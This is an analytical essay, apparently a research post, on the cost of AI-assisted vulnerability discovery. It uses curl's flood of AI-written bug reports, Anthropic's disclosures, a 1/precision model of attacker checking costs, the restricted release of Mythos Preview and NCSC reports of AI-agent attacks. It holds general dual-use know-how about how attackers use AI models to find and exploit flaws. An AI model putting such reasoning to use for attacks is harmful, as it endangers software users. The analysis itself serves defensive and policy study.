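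A price of $100 per review is plausible. Pesoli and colleagues assume half an hour to two hours of expert time at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $50 to $500 per report. Reviewing the 112 Firefox reports would then cost $5,600 to $56,000. That is the same order of magnitude as the $5,000 to $20,000 they suppose the models might have cost, though neither range was measured.

In the Firefox case, the cost of a finding also depends on what counts as one. Mozilla's developers confirmed all 112 reports as real bugs, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 accepted vulnerabilities. Reviewing therefore cost $50 to $500 per bug, or about $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability.

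Published campaigns probably make discovery look cheaper than it usually is. Pesoli and colleagues note that most come from well-funded organizations with reasons to report success, and that failed searches and overwhelming numbers of false alarms seldom become public.

### Who pays for the checks

The formula doesn't depend on who supplies the money or labor for each check, but in open source the person running the scanner often pays for the tokens and leaves the remaining checks to volunteers.

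According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's bug bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. More than 15% of reports used to be confirmed as vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. Stenberg blamed a flood of invented, AI-written reports, along with poorer work by people whom AI may have misled. Debunking the reports took time and what he called "a serious mental toll", and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

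The size of curl's rewards explains part of the problem. The average was a little over $1,100, so a report with a one in twenty chance of success was worth more than $50 to its sender. Anyone who could produce such reports for less than that profited on average, while curl's team had to read about nineteen failed reports for each successful one.

Report quality then recovered. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem, and daily.dev's summary of that post puts the confirmed rate back at about 15% to 16%. Removing the reward may have helped, but models had also improved, and we can't separate the two effects using one project's history.

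Better precision did not reduce the workload, because the number of reports had doubled since 2025. If 95% of reports in 2025 and 85% in spring 2026 were not vulnerabilities, the team was rejecting almost 80% more reports than before. Many of the rejected reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing, but somebody still had to establish that they weren't vulnerabilities.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying that the reports were better than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except under paid support contracts, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload*.

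Good reports can take longer to judge than bad ones. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides from an October talk, Stenberg (2026) estimates that judging each issue takes hours to days, and says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. At two hours each (an invented figure near the bottom of his range), Anthropic's 45 findings would have taken 90 hours, or 18 hours for each of the five vulnerabilities. Stenberg adds that the same email listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed. One of the 45 findings came with a suggested fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

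Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues against ignoring the reports. He says they are typically correct, and that leaving real vulnerabilities unfixed because AI found them would betray curl's users.

Curl's latest response, in place since 26 October, is to ask people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be less than high severity. More people can now help judge these submissions, but attackers can also read about minor flaws before a fix exists, without having to find them themselves.

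Anthropic pays for some of the checking. It or an outside firm normally reproduces a finding before reporting it, although by May it had sent maintainers 1,129 unvetted bugs at their request. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity bugs it had disclosed. Anthropic said the number was low because much of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained, some fixes had no public notice, and the people doing the work were overloaded.

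Companies that scanned their own code patched it faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code. An enterprise can assign staff to fix its own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The two counts cover different severities, so their ratio is only a rough comparison, but they are consistent with labour being the main constraint.

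Pesoli and colleagues propose that the organization running the scanner also pay to validate findings and prepare fixes, so that maintainers receive a tested patch instead of an unconfirmed bug report. They suggest judging open-source scanning by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. A cheap scanner could do well on that measure, but only if its owner pays for the validation and fixes, which are the expensive part.

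### How many alarms does an attacker have to check?

Attackers can skip much of this work because they don't have to write reports, prepare patches or avoid wasting a maintainer's time. They may also need only one flaw.

Suppose a share p of the alarms is real and an attacker checks them in random order. The expected number of checks, E, includes one check for certain. With probability 1 − p that alarm is false, and the attacker is back at the start:

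E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

E = 1 / p

So the expected number of checks needed to find the first real flaw is 1 / precision. The next table applies this formula at $100 per check. The rates are invented, except for Fort's list.

| Alarms being checked | Precision | Expected checks | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan of the invented codebase | 0.09% | 1,112 | about $111,000 |
| Same scanner on code with ten times as many flaws | 0.9% | 112 | about $11,200 |
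| Fort's top 30 to 40 findings in FreeBSD, two of them real | 5% to 7% | 15 to 20 | $1,500 to $2,000 |
| Alarms left after the full invented cascade | 83% | 1.2 | about $120 |

Attackers and defenders pay the same average price per flaw, about $111,000 in the first row. An attacker can stop after finding one, while a defender who wants all 90 has to spend $10 million.

An attacker who doesn't care which system to break into can also look for neglected software whose easy flaws nobody has removed, as in the second row. Defenders have to protect the software they run. An attacker also gains more from a good ranking, because they need only one flaw near the top of the list and can ignore those far down.

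These are averages, and an unlucky attacker will need more checks. At 5% precision, an attacker needs 20 checks on average to find a real flaw, but 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Checking may also be easier to automate for attackers. In September, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attacks suit automated tools because an attack clearly either works or doesn't. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's view that defensive work often lacks such a signal. Defenders also act on live systems, so a bad patch can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. His argument is about defending whole networks. Defenders looking for flaws in source code also have an automatic signal, at least for memory errors, as well as full test suites and knowledge of the code that outsiders may lack.

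### Why one real flaw may not be enough

The 1 / precision rule works only if the list contains a real flaw, and for an attacker with a particular target, it may not. If the target has 10,000 functions and the first scan's rates apply, the scan would flag 0.9 real flaws on average, along with about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that none of the alarms is real would be 41%, and the attacker would have to check all of them, for about $100,000, to find that out. Attackers who can choose among many targets avoid this problem because a failed search of one target only adds to their average cost.

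An attacker also needs a confirmed flaw to be exploitable. An outsider may be unable to reach the faulty code, or the system's other defences may make the flaw harmless. Pesoli and colleagues account for this by adding the cost of checking whether a confirmed flaw is exploitable, then dividing again by the share that are. If that share were one in ten (an invented figure), an attacker working through a list like Fort's would expect to check 150 to 200 findings for each exploitable flaw, compared with 15 to 20 for each confirmed one.

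Building the exploit costs even more. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts on Firefox for about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits. That is about $2,000 each, but the test environment had security features removed, and Firefox's other protections would have stopped both. They also cite a broker's reported offer of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. The offer doesn't show what an exploit costs to produce, and buyers at that level pay for exclusive, working attacks, but it suggests that reliable attacks were scarcer than suspicious functions.

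Frontier models have made it easier to turn a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview, for example, produced 181 working Firefox exploits. Nobody has published comparable results for the small models in the April dispute, so the cost of turning a flaw into an attack with those models alone is unknown.

Skilled checking is scarce for attackers too. The small models' false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD function came with specific, convincing reasons, and an attacker who can't see through them will waste as many hours as a maintainer would. Capable criminal groups and governments have people who can do this work, but a novice with a cheap scanner mostly has a long list of unchecked reports.

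Many attackers don't need to discover new vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by using stolen or abused credentials in 22%. Much of that exploitation involved known vulnerabilities that the victims had not patched. Cheaper discovery matters to an attacker only if it costs less than these alternatives, or if the target is too well defended to enter any other way.

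### Open tools or restricted models?

Fort argues for cheap coverage. He concludes from this that hiding flaw-finding tools doesn't make software safer, and that maintainers should have them. AISLE released its scanner for anyone to use.

His argument is strongest for maintainers who know their own code, have time to check the results, and can fix what they find. It is weaker for projects like curl, whose maintainers lack that time. A public scanner also gives attackers the same list, and they can stop reading once they find one useful flaw. That advantage shrinks if maintainers scan first and fix the top of the list, so the outcome depends on who has more capacity to check and act.

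Anthropic argued in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without such safeguards would soon make exploiting flawed software much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Evidence that small models can find flaws cheaply therefore does little to refute the case for restricting release. It could even strengthen that case, because the ability to exploit flaws is more valuable when more confirmed flaws are available.

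Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside assessment from June, found Mythos Preview's advantage in similar places. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less certain about discovery. It counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 organizations and found that April's count was 142% above the 2025 baseline and May's was 262% above it. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so extra spending could explain much of the rise, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably comes mainly from fewer false positives and better prioritization.

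That advantage affects the largest item in the cost formula. With the invented prices, cutting false alarms tenfold saves about $100,000 per flaw when people review everything, while a free scanner saves $11. Epoch AI also suggests that skill at building exploits partly explains the lower false positive rate, since a model that can demonstrate an attack has confirmed the flaw. If so, finding flaws and building exploits are harder to separate than the debate assumes, and someone else has to confirm the findings of a weak model that can't demonstrate them.

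The evidence for this conclusion was thin. It came mostly from the impressions of users such as Cloudflare and curl's maintainers, and didn't include false positive rates for several models on the same code. Curl is also an awkward example, because only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos claimed there survived review. DeepBinary has since given the conclusion some support, as the two strongest models had far fewer reports fail validation than the other five, although Mythos wasn't among them. Epoch AI's point about prioritization looks weaker, because reviewers have often lowered the severity ratings that Claude models assigned.

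Prioritization could help attackers in another way. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into a high-severity attack. A model that does this reliably would make minor flaws more valuable to attackers, including those curl now discusses in public.

### Do recent attacks show cheap discovery?

In a blog post on 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used freely available AI agent frameworks, originally built for authorized security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. As recently as September, Martin had reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

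The agents in these attacks automatically searched organizations' internet-facing systems for familiar weaknesses and tried to exploit them. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC's statement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the NCSC's account suggests they are not proof that cheap models can now find new vulnerabilities.

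This is an easier search than looking for an unknown flaw in source code. Familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected service, are often common across the internet, and the agent can test a suspicion by trying it. Weak models do best when flaws are common and suspicions are easy to check. The attacks are good evidence that cheap models can help attackers without discovering anything new, which matters for policy even if it doesn't settle the dispute about discovery.

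The report also can't show that weak models are unable to find new flaws. Incident responders see only the attacks that somebody notices and investigates. The activity the NCSC described was noisy, and an attacker with a valuable zero-day would have good reason to be quieter. Illegally resold access may include frontier models, so some of these attacks may not have involved weak models.

A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute has built, although its designers had planted no flaw in it. Solving it was closer to discovery than the autumn attacks were. But the NCSC linked the result to the progress of frontier models, so it provides little evidence about what cheap models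 can find.
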